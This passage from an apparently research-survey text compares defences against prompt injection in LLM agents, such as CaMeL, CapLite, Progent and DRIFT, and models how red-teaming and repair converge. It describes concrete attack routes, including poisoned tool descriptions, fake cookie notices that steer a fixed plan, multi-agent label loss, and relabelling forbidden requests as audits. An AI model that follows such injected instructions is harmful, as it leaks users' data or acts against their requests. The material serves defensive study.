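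Other researchers have found much lower utility. In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran CaMeL on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It stopped every attack but completed only about 38% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 64% without a defence, and used about seven times as many tokens. On AgentDyn, where the agent has to change its plans according to what it reads, CaMeL completed no tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *DRIFT* and *SecureClaw* each present a competing defence.

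A weak planning model explains some of this loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their own extension of CaMeL tended to lose less utility as models became more capable. But *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL on five large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, with attacks that tamper with the user's own task. The attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time, but CaMeL completed only 13.3% of the benchmark's tasks when there was no attack. CaMeL's security result is therefore consistent across these tests, but its utility depends heavily on the user's task.

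The hardest tasks for a fixed plan are those in which the agent must look before it can act. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. The planning model cannot see the screen, so it must write instructions in advance for every situation it expects, such as a browser that is already open or a notice that covers the page. These plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with about 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. About half of each computer-use plan never ran. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard set of computer tasks.

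### Plans that can change

Three other defences try to recover some of this usefulness by letting the plan change while the agent works.

In *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model first draws up a graph of the tool calls it will need and how they depend on one another. During the task, the agent may add calls that only read information, but not calls that change anything, such as sending money. This leaves a gap when the user and the attacker want the same tool. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the plan already contains a payment, and the attacker only has to change the account number.

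An and colleagues try to close this gap with a decoy. They prompt the model to put any instruction it finds in the bill into a new tool call when it fills in the missing account number. The software only simulates that call, so the model treats the instruction as dealt with and returns to the user's payment. With GPT-4o-mini, four standard attacks succeeded 0.69% of the time on average, and the agent completed 67% of ordinary tasks, compared with 68% without the defence. The decoy cannot guarantee protection, because it works only if the model puts the injected instruction in the new call.

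DRIFT allows larger departures from the plan. It starts with a list of expected tool calls and a checklist for their arguments, such as the cities in a flight booking. DRIFT lets the agent depart from the list to read something. If a departure would change something or contact someone, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's request, and DRIFT asks the user when it does not. Another language model removes conflicting instructions from the agent's memory.

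Li and colleagues tested these parts separately on GPT-4o-mini. With only the fixed plan, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time and the agent completed 43% of ordinary tasks. Allowing departures from the plan raised utility to 58% and attack success to 5.4%. Removing suspicious instructions lowered attack success to 1.4% while barely reducing utility. However, a filter based on a language model does the removing, so some of DRIFT's protection is of a kind that adaptive attackers have repeatedly overcome. Li and colleagues did try two adaptive attacks on it, but these raised the success rate by less than one percentage point.

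*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules instead of a plan. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted tool calls, including which argument values are allowed. The model can revise the list as the agent learns more. A conventional logic solver compares each revision with the previous list. The revision takes effect at once unless it permits something new, in which case it needs approval.

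On GPT-4o, Progent reduced AgentDojo's attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every expansion approved automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so the reviewing might be manageable. Shi and colleagues also report that Progent preserved utility, but Wang and colleagues found that utility fell below 0.3 on GPT-4o-mini. Results with one model are evidently a poor guide to results with another.

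### CapLite

All four systems depend on the agent's own model to write what the code enforces, whether that is a program, a graph, a checklist or a list of rules. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) asked in *CapLite* whether small models can write these reliably, and built an alternative that doesn't require them to. Small models matter because people increasingly run agents on their own devices.

CapLite distinguishes reads, which only retrieve information, from writes, which change something or contact someone. Code classifies each tool by the verbs in its name and description. For example, "search" indicates a read and "send" indicates a write. CapLite blocks any tool it cannot classify. Within each write, code also separates authority arguments, which determine whom or what the action affects, from other arguments such as message text and dates. Authority arguments include recipients, accounts,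 amounts, files and web addresses.

The Planner is a model call that receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation. It commits the agent to a list of writes and leaves a blank for any value that the agent must look up. The Reader then retrieves information and can adapt its searches to what it finds, but it cannot add, remove or reorder writes.

The Binder fills the blanks. Code extracts possible values from what the Reader found, and for an authority argument it keeps only those that also appear in the user's request. The Binder's model only chooses one of the remaining values or reports that none fits. Another model call writes any message text.

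The Mediator is ordinary code that checks each write just before it runs. It requires every authority argument to match a value in the request exactly, so a request that mentions 100 does not authorise a payment of 1. If a check fails, the Mediator stops that write and all later ones. It also checks the destination of every read, since a web address can carry stolen data.

Xu and colleagues call the resulting guarantee write integrity. It consists of two properties that hold in every run:

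- The writes that CapLite carries out are the Planner's committed writes, in the same order and starting from the first, though it may stop before the end. The Planner commits them before any model reads a tool's output.
- Every authority argument of every write that CapLite carries out is a value stated in the user's request or one that the user has confirmed.

An injection therefore cannot add a write or direct one to a recipient the user never named. The same rules make CapLite stricter than CaMeL about the reminder to Bob. The Planner would commit to sending one e-mail and leave the address blank. The Reader would find the address in the latest e-mail, but the user never typed it, so CapLite would have to ask the user. CaMeL could send the reminder without asking if Bob's address was already on a trusted list.

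### Fifteen models

Xu and colleagues tested CapLite and the four earlier defences on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which have between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. On each model, they ran 929 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker's goal required a tool call, for a total of 13,935 attacks per defence. All the attacks used one standard template. Attack counts are totals across the models, and all other results are averages.

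| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28.0k |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63.4k |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60.5k |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28.1k |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93.7k |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17.1k |

The more secure defences generally have lower utility. CapLite is the exception, with slightly higher utility than CaMeL and less than a fifth of its token use. It also used fewer tokens than the undefended agent, but this overstates its efficiency because it completed fewer tasks. Dividing tokens by utility under attack gives about 59,000 tokens per completed task for CapLite, 56,000 for the undefended agent and 344,000 for CaMeL.

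The loss of utility is the larger burden. CapLite completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent, and a better model did not remove the gap. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two larger models in the study, CapLite and CaMeL each completed 42.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 90.7% without a defence. On the smaller Gemma-4-12B, which writes CaMeL's programs reliably, CaMeL completed 53.6% and CapLite 41.2%. Unlike CapLite's list of writes, CaMeL's programs can repeat a step for every item in a list or choose between actions based on what they find.

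The Mediator causes only part of the loss in utility. When Xu and colleagues removed it in a test on eight of the models, utility rose from 25.6% to 31.2%, still far below the undefended agent's 47.2%. Without the Mediator, the attacker succeeded in 106 of 7,432 attempts. Most of CapLite's failures had other causes. In 43% of them, the Planner had committed to the wrong writes or missed one that the task needed.

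The test also counted a task as failed whenever CapLite asked the user to confirm a value, which happened in 123 of the 1,455 ordinary runs. If the user had answered correctly and all those tasks had then succeeded, utility would have risen from 28.1% to 36.6%. A real user would therefore complete somewhat more tasks with CapLite than the table shows, but would have to answer a question in about one task in twelve.

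### Wrong rules and broken programs

The four earlier defences fail in different ways when the model makes a mistake. Suppose Progent's model writes a rule that lets the agent send e-mail to anyone, when the user only wanted to write to Alice. If an injection then gets the agent to write to an attacker, the code lets the message through because it complies with the rule. Nothing in the system can detect the mistake, because the code checks each action against the faulty rule itself.

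Revising the rules gives attackers another opening. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by e-mail. The tools needed depend on what the list says, so the model must widen the rules after reading it, based on text that somebody else wrote. A malicious e-mail can prompt the model to widen them further. Progent reliably identifies every expansion, but whoever approves it still has to distinguish legitimate expansions from malicious ones. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the revisions seem to have taken effect without human review. A careful reviewer would presumably have stopped many of the 676 successful attacks.

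A mistake in a CaMeL program usually has a different result. If the program contains a syntax error, the interpreter cannot run it, so the user's task fails but the attacker gains nothing. A faulty program that does run must still follow data rules that CaMeL's developers wrote and the agent's model cannot change. IBM's Granite-4.2-8B failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs. CaMeL can ask for up to ten corrections before giving up, which is one reason it used so many tokens. Of CaMeL's 20 failures against attacks, 17 occurred on a single model with 2.6 billion parameters.

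Attacks against Progent succeeded more often on the larger of two Qwen3 models, 14.2% of the time on Qwen3-32B compared with 3.0% on Qwen3-1.7B. The larger model was also easier to hijack without a defence, probably because it was better at carrying out the attacker's instructions, and the rules it wrote were not good enough to make up for this. Newer models may be different, since the rate on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was only 2.4%. But in *Beyond Instruction Override*, attacks got past Progent 15.4% of the time on large models, so defenders can't rely on a model being large or new.

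Some of the low attack counts also come from agents that did very little and so had few chances to do what an attacker wanted. DRIFT allowed no successful attacks on four of the 15 models, but it completed fewer than 10% of the attacked tasks on each of them.

### Why more attempts do not help the attacker

An attacker can get past most defences by trying repeatedly, because each attempt has some chance p of success. For an action that CapLite's guarantee rules out, p is zero, so more attempts do not help. The attacker also cannot raise p by learning from failures. Even if an injection took complete control of every model that reads untrusted text, the Mediator would still reject a recipient the user had not named.

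The test results alone could not establish this. After 13,935 attacks without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.021%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. The main test also used static attacks, so it is weak evidence about adaptive attackers. The reason to believe CapLite's zero success rate is the argument from its design. The experiments mainly check that the code does what its developers intended.

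To test this further, Xu and colleagues wrote attacks aimed at CapLite's design, including one that planted a false record matching the user's description of a file or event. None succeeded, although they made only 272 such attempts. They also used a separate program to inspect the logs of 25,452 runs, and it found no violation of either property.

A developer who relies on a model's resistance to injections needs thousands of new trials whenever the model changes. With CapLite's guarantee, replacing the model can lower utility but cannot weaken write integrity, so only the utility tests need repeating. The code itself could contain an error, and an attacker who found it could exploit it repeatedly. But a programmer can fix such an error permanently, which is seldom possible with a weakness in a language model.

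Retries can still weaken CapLite's guarantee because it makes an exception for values that the user confirms. An attacker who plants a false address may cause CapLite to ask the user to confirm it, and a user who sees enough of these requests may eventually approve one. The evaluation left every request unanswered, so its result of zero doesn't measure how often users would approve a false address. An operator could prevent such approvals by removing the option to confirm, but the agent would then fail every task in which the user describes a recipient without naming one.

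### What the guarantee leaves out

The text of a message is not an authority argument, so CapLite does not restrict it. Suppose a user asks the agent to answer an e-mail from a supplier and types the supplier's address. The supplier's e-mail could contain an injection that leads the Reader to look up confidential prices and the composing model to include them in the reply. The agent would carry out exactly one write, to the address the user gave, and both properties would hold. CaMeL's rules about who may read a piece of data could stop this leak if somebody had written one for the prices, but CapLite has no such rules.

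Dates and times are also unprotected, so an injection could move a meeting. Every authority argument must appear in the request, but nothing ensures that each one ends up in the right place. If the user names two people, a hijacked model might choose the wrong one to fill a blank the Planner left.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the agent's final answer. One AgentDojo attack only tries to get an AI travel agent to recommend a particular hotel. Xu and colleagues excluded this attack's 20 cases per model from their attack count because it requires no write. In their example, CapLite, Progent, IPIGuard and the undefended agent all repeated the attacker's recommendation. CaMeL did not, because its planning model never read the hotel review that contained the attack.

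Such manipulation is a greater practical risk than An and colleagues suggest. They consider the risk limited because manipulation seldom leads to a concrete action, but people ask an agent about hotels in order to book one, and no check on the agent's tools can stop the user from taking that action. Tallam and Miller suggest scanning CaMeL's answers for suspicious instructions before the user sees them, which would help with some attacks but would bring back a filter that can make mistakes.

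An attacker can mislead an agent even when the agent follows a fixed plan. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this attack, which they call branch steering, with advertisements that imitated a cookie notice. Their planning model had sensibly included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and arrived at the attacker's site. CaMeL's rules about data are little use against this attack, because a rule can specify who may receive an e-mail but not whether a click at a certain point on the screen is safe.

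The protection can also disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL's fixed plans but without its data rules. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. One agent retrieved the applications, which contained an injection, and a coordinating agent passed the summary to a third agent that could send messages. The third agent treated everything from the coordinator as its user's instructions, so it planned a second message that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

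The proposed remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, which preserves the labels that would otherwise be lost. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent individually, and never with the separate channels. The benchmark's standard attacks seldom exploited this loss of labels, but anyone who knew about it could write one that did.

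### Poisoned tool descriptions

CaMeL and CapLite both assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. The planning model must read them before planning, so keeping untrusted e-mails away from it does not protect it if an attacker wrote one of the descriptions. This risk is realistic because many agents now connect to tools that outside companies run and describe.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack and proposes a defence called Tool-Guard. In its example, a user asks an agent to transfer money between two accounts. The agent also has access to a tool for backing up account information, and an attacker has added a sentence to the tool's description instructing the agent to e-mail the account details elsewhere before any transfer. The agent never uses the backup tool, but it reads the description while planning and adds the e-mail to its plan.

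The researchers altered about 40% of the tool descriptions in AgentDojo, choosing tools that the agent seldom used, and ran the agent on GPT-4o. They tested five defences, including DRIFT and Progent. For these two, they wrote extra text to mislead the models that produce the rules. The defences stopped some of the attacks, but attacks still succeeded at a relatively high rate. Two of the researchers, Hao Li and Ning Zhang, had also developed DRIFT.

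Tool-Guard starts with all the tools in one group. Before each tool call, it checks whether the call serves the user's request and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results. If the call fails the check, Tool-Guard treats it as possibly influenced by another tool's description and moves the called tool into a second group. From then on, the model plans each step twice, seeing only one group's descriptions each time. In the bank example, the e-mail tool would move to the second group, so the model would no longer see the backup tool's description when deciding whether to send an e-mail. The user could still ask for an e-mail later, because the e-mail tool would still be available.

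Tool-Guard reduced successful attacks to a negligible level without a noticeable loss of utility, and used about one and a half times as many tokens as an undefended agent. It also resisted several attack variants written with the defence in mind. But it must detect a suspicious call before it can separate the tools, so it does not offer a guarantee like CapLite's, and an attacker who gets one call past the check has succeeded.

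Nobody has reported a similar test of CapLite. Its Mediator should still reject an account number that appears only in a poisoned description, because the user never stated it. However, the Planner could commit to sending an unwanted e-mail to someone the user had named. CapLite's code also relies on the tools' documentation to decide which arguments need protection, so an attacker who could edit that documentation might weaken the check. An operator can reduce the risk by reviewing each description when installing a tool and blocking later changes. This is far less work than screening e-mail, because an agent may have a few dozen tools but receives new messages every day.

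## Finding and repairing failures after release

Guarantees like CapLite's don't cover every failure, and many systems have no such guarantees. Defenders therefore have to find attacks that work and repair the system, as OpenAI did with Atlas. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask when this process fully protects a system and how much a defender should spend on it.

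### How long full coverage takes

In their model, the attack surface is the set of attacks that someone could currently try. An attack is a particular input together with its setting, such as the earlier conversation, the documents involved and the tools available. The defence covers an attack if it reliably stops it, and every other attack is open. Testing and repair proceed in rounds, under three assumptions:

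- Discovery: in every round, testers find each open attack with a probability of at least ε, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
- Effective repair: once testers find an attack, the defence covers it by the next round.
- Retention: the defence never loses coverage of an attack.

Suppose the surface contains N attacks and does not change. Let T be the first round at which none of them is open. Then

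P(T > t) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t.

The proof starts with a single attack. The attack survives each round with probability at most 1 − ε, because discovery leads to repair. Retention ensures that a repaired attack stays closed, so the probability that the attack is still open after t rounds is at most (1 − ε)^t. The probability that at least one of the N attacks is open is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, which gives the bound. The rounds need not be independent, because the discovery assumption holds regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Majumdar and Chavan also provide a computer-checked version of the proof.

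With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance per round of discovering each one, the bound first falls below 5% at round 986. A simpler formula in the paper, t ≥ ln(N/δ)/ε, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure, gives 991. The defence covers all 1,000 attacks within 991 rounds with at least 95% probability. That takes 2.7 years at one round a day, or about six weeks if testing and repair are automatic and run every hour.

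The number of attacks has little effect on the number of rounds needed. By the same formula, a million attacks would take 1,682 rounds. Lowering the chance of discovery to 0.1% would instead raise the total for 1,000 attacks to 9,904 rounds. Because ε has to hold for every attack, the time needed depends mostly on the attack that testers are least likely to find.

A repair that stops a whole family of similar attacks saves far more time than one that stops a single attack. Suppose testers try one of 1,000 attacks at random in each round, including those they have already repaired. If each repair stops only the attack they tried, stopping all 1,000 takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten families of 100 and each repair stops a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds.

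The model also tolerates imperfect repairs. If a repair works only half the time, the waiting time roughly doubles, provided that failed repairs do not undo earlier ones. The chance of discovery can also fall over time, but not too quickly. If the chance of finding an attack in round t is 1/(t + 1), testers will eventually find it. If the chance is 1/(t + 1)², there is a 50% chance that they never will, even though the chance in every round is above zero. An organisation that uses a testing method less and less may therefore never find some attacks.

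### When new attacks keep appearing

A real attack surface grows as developers add tools or allow longer conversations. Majumdar and Chavan show that the defence still covers each attack eventually, as long as testers always have some minimum chance of finding it. But the defence may never cover all attacks at once.

Suppose one new attack becomes possible each round, and testers have a 1% chance per round of finding each open attack. An attack then stays open for 100 rounds on average, so the number of open attacks eventually levels off at about 100, although the particular attacks change over the years.

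Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes the stronger claim that some harmful prompts will get past any fixed set of guardrails. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev considers statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits", where the policy forbids the prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, but infinitely many prompts are forbidden, so the statement is true of some forbidden prompts.

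Suppose the checker could prove the statement for one of these prompts. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that prompt, and output it. The program has to store n, which takes about log₂ n bits, but the rest of it has a fixed length. For large n, the whole program is shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement. So there are true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker cannot prove.

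The argument is weaker when it extends this result to real guardrails. These truths concern how long a program must be to output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without determining that length. A filter that rejected every message would stop all attacks without proving anything, but it would be unusable. The proof does not cover harmless messages, so it doesn't show that a usable filter must let some attacks through. The failure of most of the twelve defences in the 2025 study is better evidence for that claim.

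Vassilev also states a version for real systems, which limit prompt length and so have a finite number of possible prompts. This appears to conflict with the bound above, by which repeated repairs eventually cover a finite surface. Majumdar and Chavan point out that the two results can't both apply to the same finite set of attacks and the same class of defences. Both can hold if the repairs eventually produce a defence outside the class Vassilev considers, or if the finite surface is only part of a larger one. Vassilev assumes far fewer rules than possible prompts, whereas the repair model lets the defence keep growing.

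Both papers recommend searching for new attacks and updating the defence. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct a prompt that works, so each update can still make their task harder. NIST, where Vassilev works, cites the proof as support for replacing "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating.

### Faster discovery or faster repair

Eventual coverage does not help people harmed before the repair. Majumdar and Chavan study this risk by modeling a race to find one vulnerability as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a choice and the other responds after seeing it. The defender first chooses m, the rate at which testers find the vulnerability, and μ, the rate at which staff end a compromise. The attacker then chooses how much effort, a, to put into searching.

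If r is the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort, the attacker finds the vulnerability first with probability

ra / (ra + m),

and the compromise then lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker gains v for each unit of time that the compromise lasts and pays c for each unit of effort. Choosing the effort that maximises expected profit leads to a simple rule: the attacker stays away if

mμ ≥ vr/c.

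Otherwise the probability of compromise is 1 − √(mμc/vr). Faster repair therefore not only limits the damage but also discourages attackers, because a vulnerability that will soon be closed is worth less effort to find.

In the numerical experiments, m and μ both start at 1. For each unit of compromise time, the attacker gains 4 and the defender loses 8. Each unit increase in m costs the defender 0.6, and each unit increase in μ costs 1.2. The table compares a defender who can pay only for faster discovery with one who can also pay for faster repair. The defender's total is spending plus expected loss, and the totals for an attacker cost of 0.25 follow from the model's formulas.

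| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Expected compromise time: discovery only | Discovery and repair | Defender's total: discovery only | Discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 6.57 | 4.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 5.73 | 3.71 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 3.40 | 2.58 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When attacker cost is lowest, the defender who can fund both puts all the extra money into repair. This lowers the probability of compromise only from 79% to 73%, but each compromise ends in less than half the time. At an attacker cost of 0.25, the probability is 58% for both defenders and the whole improvement comes from shorter compromises, so a company that counted only its security incidents would see no benefit from its spending on repair.

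At 0.6, both defenders spend just enough to make an attack unprofitable. At 4 and above, the existing protection is enough, and neither spends more. If faster discovery and faster repair both cost enough, the defender does best to accept some attacks rather than pay to deter them.

These are model units, which Majumdar and Chavan call "illustrative rather than calibrated", so a compromise time of 0.30 does not translate into hours or days. The threshold of 4 is the attacker's assumed gain and would change with it. The model's useful qualitative result is that repair becomes more valuable as attacks get cheaper. Attacks on agents often cost only a few dollars.

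The model also assumes that harm grows steadily for as long as the compromise lasts. That fits an altered software release like Cline's, which reaches more people the longer it stays available. But an injection that makes an assistant forward a confidential e-mail does its harm within seconds, and no repair can reverse it. For such attacks, a defender should put more weight on discovery, or on preventing the action, than the table suggests.

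### Thousands of copies of one attack

The discovery assumption requires testers to have some chance of finding each open attack. Automated attackers can seem very productive and still have no chance of finding some attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write successful injections, and developers can then train an agent to resist those injections.

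PISmith succeeded at least once against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. He et al. trained one copy of the model on each collection of injections, then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that were new to them. The most successful of the three attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of the tasks and the other copy in 27.5%.

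They repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, in which the model imitates recorded safe behaviour instead of earning rewards. The table also includes PIPETTE, their own automated attacker. Each figure is the success rate after training of the strongest of the three attacks.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
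|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith supplied the larger collection in all four comparisons with RL-Hammer and led to a weaker defence in three. But the differences involve few tasks. The largest, 19 hijacked tasks against 11, falls just short of conventional statistical significance if the two sets of results are treated as independent, and the other three are one or two tasks each. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen model, so the rates are higher than they would be for average tasks.

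This is probably because both attackers keep reusing a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete. Their developers tried to encourage variety but measured it by differences in wording or by the randomness of the output. RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such near-duplicates may learn to resist one trick and remain vulnerable to others.

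To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection diverts the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a short list of techniques. They then measured, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from a different source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 early in its run, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after its first 50 training steps. PIPETTE, which rewards its attacker for successful injections that the current list doesn't explain, reached about 0.6. A language model assigned these scores, and nobody has compared them with human judgements.

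PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections, and it led to the strongest defence, so more injections are not harmful in themselves. He and colleagues do not claim that lack of variety is the only reason PISmith's collection did worse, since the collections also differed in size and in how the attackers sampled them. Still, the results are consistent with the arithmetic of attack families, in which thousands of working injections from one family may help the defender little more than a single example. A company can therefore infer little about how many kinds of attack remain from the number it has found.

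The study also shows how repair can reduce usefulness. Training the Llama model to imitate safe behaviour gave the lowest attack success rates, but even with PIPETTE's injections it cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the model completed from 40.2% to 29.9%. He and colleagues avoided this loss with a training method that gives feedback on each token. The trainer knows where the injection is, so it can compare how likely each token would be if the model were told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if the model were told to obey. The method rewards tokens that are more likely under the instruction to ignore it. The model also learns to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. After this training, the Llama model completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks.

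After training with the full method, a search of up to 248 attempts hijacked Qwen3.6-27B in 5% of the 40 tasks, compared with 70% before training and 30% with the older SecOPD method. The attacker was a small 4-billion-parameter model, so a stronger one might do better. The attacks used in training all came from a single run against the original model, so they could not reveal weaknesses that the training itself introduced. A defender would still have to test the repaired model for those.

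### Repairs written by another model

In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) repair the software around the model instead of retraining the model. Their system, HARD, maintains two defences. One is a written policy that the agent's model receives with each task. The other, called the gate, is a set of code rules that block tool calls matching certain patterns.

HARD first runs a set of attacks on the agent, and a language model identifies the ones that succeed. A second model reads the record of each failure and decides whether a policy principle or a gate rule would have better prevented it. It then passes the record to a model that revises that defence. The revising model is instructed to write general rules that don't depend on details of one test, and to avoid blocking legitimate work. The process repeats for several rounds without a person diagnosing the failures.

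Ruan and colleagues ran it on half of the attacks in each category and tested the result on the other half. The attacks came mainly from AgentCanary, a benchmark that several of them helped build. The paper gives two conflicting sets of results for HARD, and the table shows both as a range. The figures in the other columns come from the paper's main table, and the best handwritten defence is whichever of three was most effective in each row.

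| Type of attack | No added defence | Best handwritten defence | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request from the user | 66.3% | 36.1% | 12.1–15.4% |
| Instructions in content the agent reads | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.0–1.3% |
| False entries in the agent's memory | 63.9% | 36.5% | 6.7–13.9% |
| Tampered add-on skill | 60.5% | 39.5% | 7.4–10.2% |

HARD was the most effective defence in every row, whichever set is correct. The agent using it completed 91% to 97% of ordinary tasks, about the same as the undefended agent. There were only 25 of these tasks, too few to show a small loss of usefulness.

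All these attacks were static. HARD did much worse when an attacker kept revising a malicious request in response to the agent's behaviour. Such attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time against HARD, 30.1% against the best handwritten defence and 36.1% with no added defence. The difference between HARD and the handwritten defence is about three of the 83 test tasks, which could easily be chance.

The gate caused part of this weakness. In another adaptive test, the attacker spread a harmful request over several messages that each looked reasonable. Over five rounds, a version of HARD that could revise only the gate wrote 97 rules. They lowered the attack success rate from 36.6% to 23.2% on the tasks used for revision, but on new tasks the rate fell only from 30.9% with no added defence to 26.5%. The rules were mostly specific to particular attacks.

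A version that could revise only the policy let 4.8% of these attacks through, compared with 12.1% for the version with both defences. In one case, the attacker assembled a forbidden command from harmless-looking pieces. None of the gate's rules matched it, and the combined version ran the command, while the policy-only version refused. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the combined version's policy was weaker because so many failures went to the gate, which left the policy fewer from which to learn general principles.

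Code rules worked better when an attack always took the same recognisable form. After one failure, the gate gained a rule that blocked searches for programs that run with administrator privileges. The policy was updated after the same failure but made an exception for authorised security audits, so the attacker only had to call the request an audit.

The model that writes the repairs also affects how many of users' tasks the agent completes. With GLM-5.2 writing them, the agent completed 85.9% of tasks when its memory contained false entries, up from 57.8% without repairs. With GPT-5.5, the attack success rate also fell, from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the agent completed only 7.2% of tasks. A developer who automated repairs and checked only the attack success rate would not notice that the agent had become almost useless.

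### Patches that leave a way in

A correct repair can also fail. *SkillSecurer* (2026), which describes a system for finding and patching weaknesses in the skills that people install on agents, reports tests of five skills on six models. Before patching, 13 of the 30 combinations carried out the unsafe action, and three still did afterwards. In one of the three, the patch told the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's consent, but the model ignored the instruction and ran the program. In the other two, the patch was in a troubleshooting section that the agents did not consult before acting.

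Patches to ordinary code take effect more reliably, but they may not cover every route to the same flaw. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes a case in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, where a repair added a check in two places where the software loaded tools but missed a third, equivalent place. The missed place later received its own entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. A test that only repeated the original attack would have passed, because that attack no longer worked.

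Both failures are consistent with the repair model, which allows for repairs that work only some of the time. But a defender who records a vulnerability as closed stops looking for it, so its chance of discovery may fall close to zero. Testers therefore need to try variants of a repaired attack as well as the original.

### Whether repairs last

Retention is the assumption that the model can least afford to lose. Suppose that testers find each open attack with a probability of 1% per round, as before, but that each covered attack has a 0.1% chance of reopening. In the long run, the share of attacks that are open settles at

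0.1% / (0.1% + 1%) ≈ 9%.

About 91 of 1,000 attacks would be open at any given time, even though the attack surface never grows and every repair works at first. More testing would lower that number but could not keep it at zero.

Some evidence suggests that updates can preserve earlier protection. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that learns from new types of jailbreak. It needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against a new type, and it kept its accuracy on the kinds of prompts from its original training. However, keeping the original knowledge is an easier test than keeping every later repair through a long series of updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter already in use that went through six rounds of updates as new threats appeared. The current filter helps select the training data for its successor, so a mistake in one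 version could carry over to the next.

Developers who build on another company's model face the added difficulty that it can change without their doing anything. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that a provider may replace a model but keep its name. Google, for example, offers a name that always leads to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. The study found that six of nine providers publish safety comparisons between versions, but a general comparison doesn't show whether a particular repair still works with a customer's own tools and instructions.

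Majumdar and Chavan propose keeping a growing list of attacks that every new version must block, along with harmless requests that it must let through. The harmless requests prevent a developer from passing the test by blocking everything. Majumdar and Chavan also built a small demonstration that checks such requirements automatically. The list can only show that the defence still stops the listed attacks, so a claim that it protects against a whole family of attacks needs a separate argument.

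The burden of these checks depends on what the developer is testing. A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text needs one run per attack, while an agent whose behaviour varies needs about 3,000 to show that the attack succeeds less than 0.1% of the time. For a list of 1,000 repaired attacks, testing the agent takes three million runs after every update, or about 15 billion tokens at 5,000 tokens per run. A developer could test a sample instead, but might miss a repair that had stopped working.
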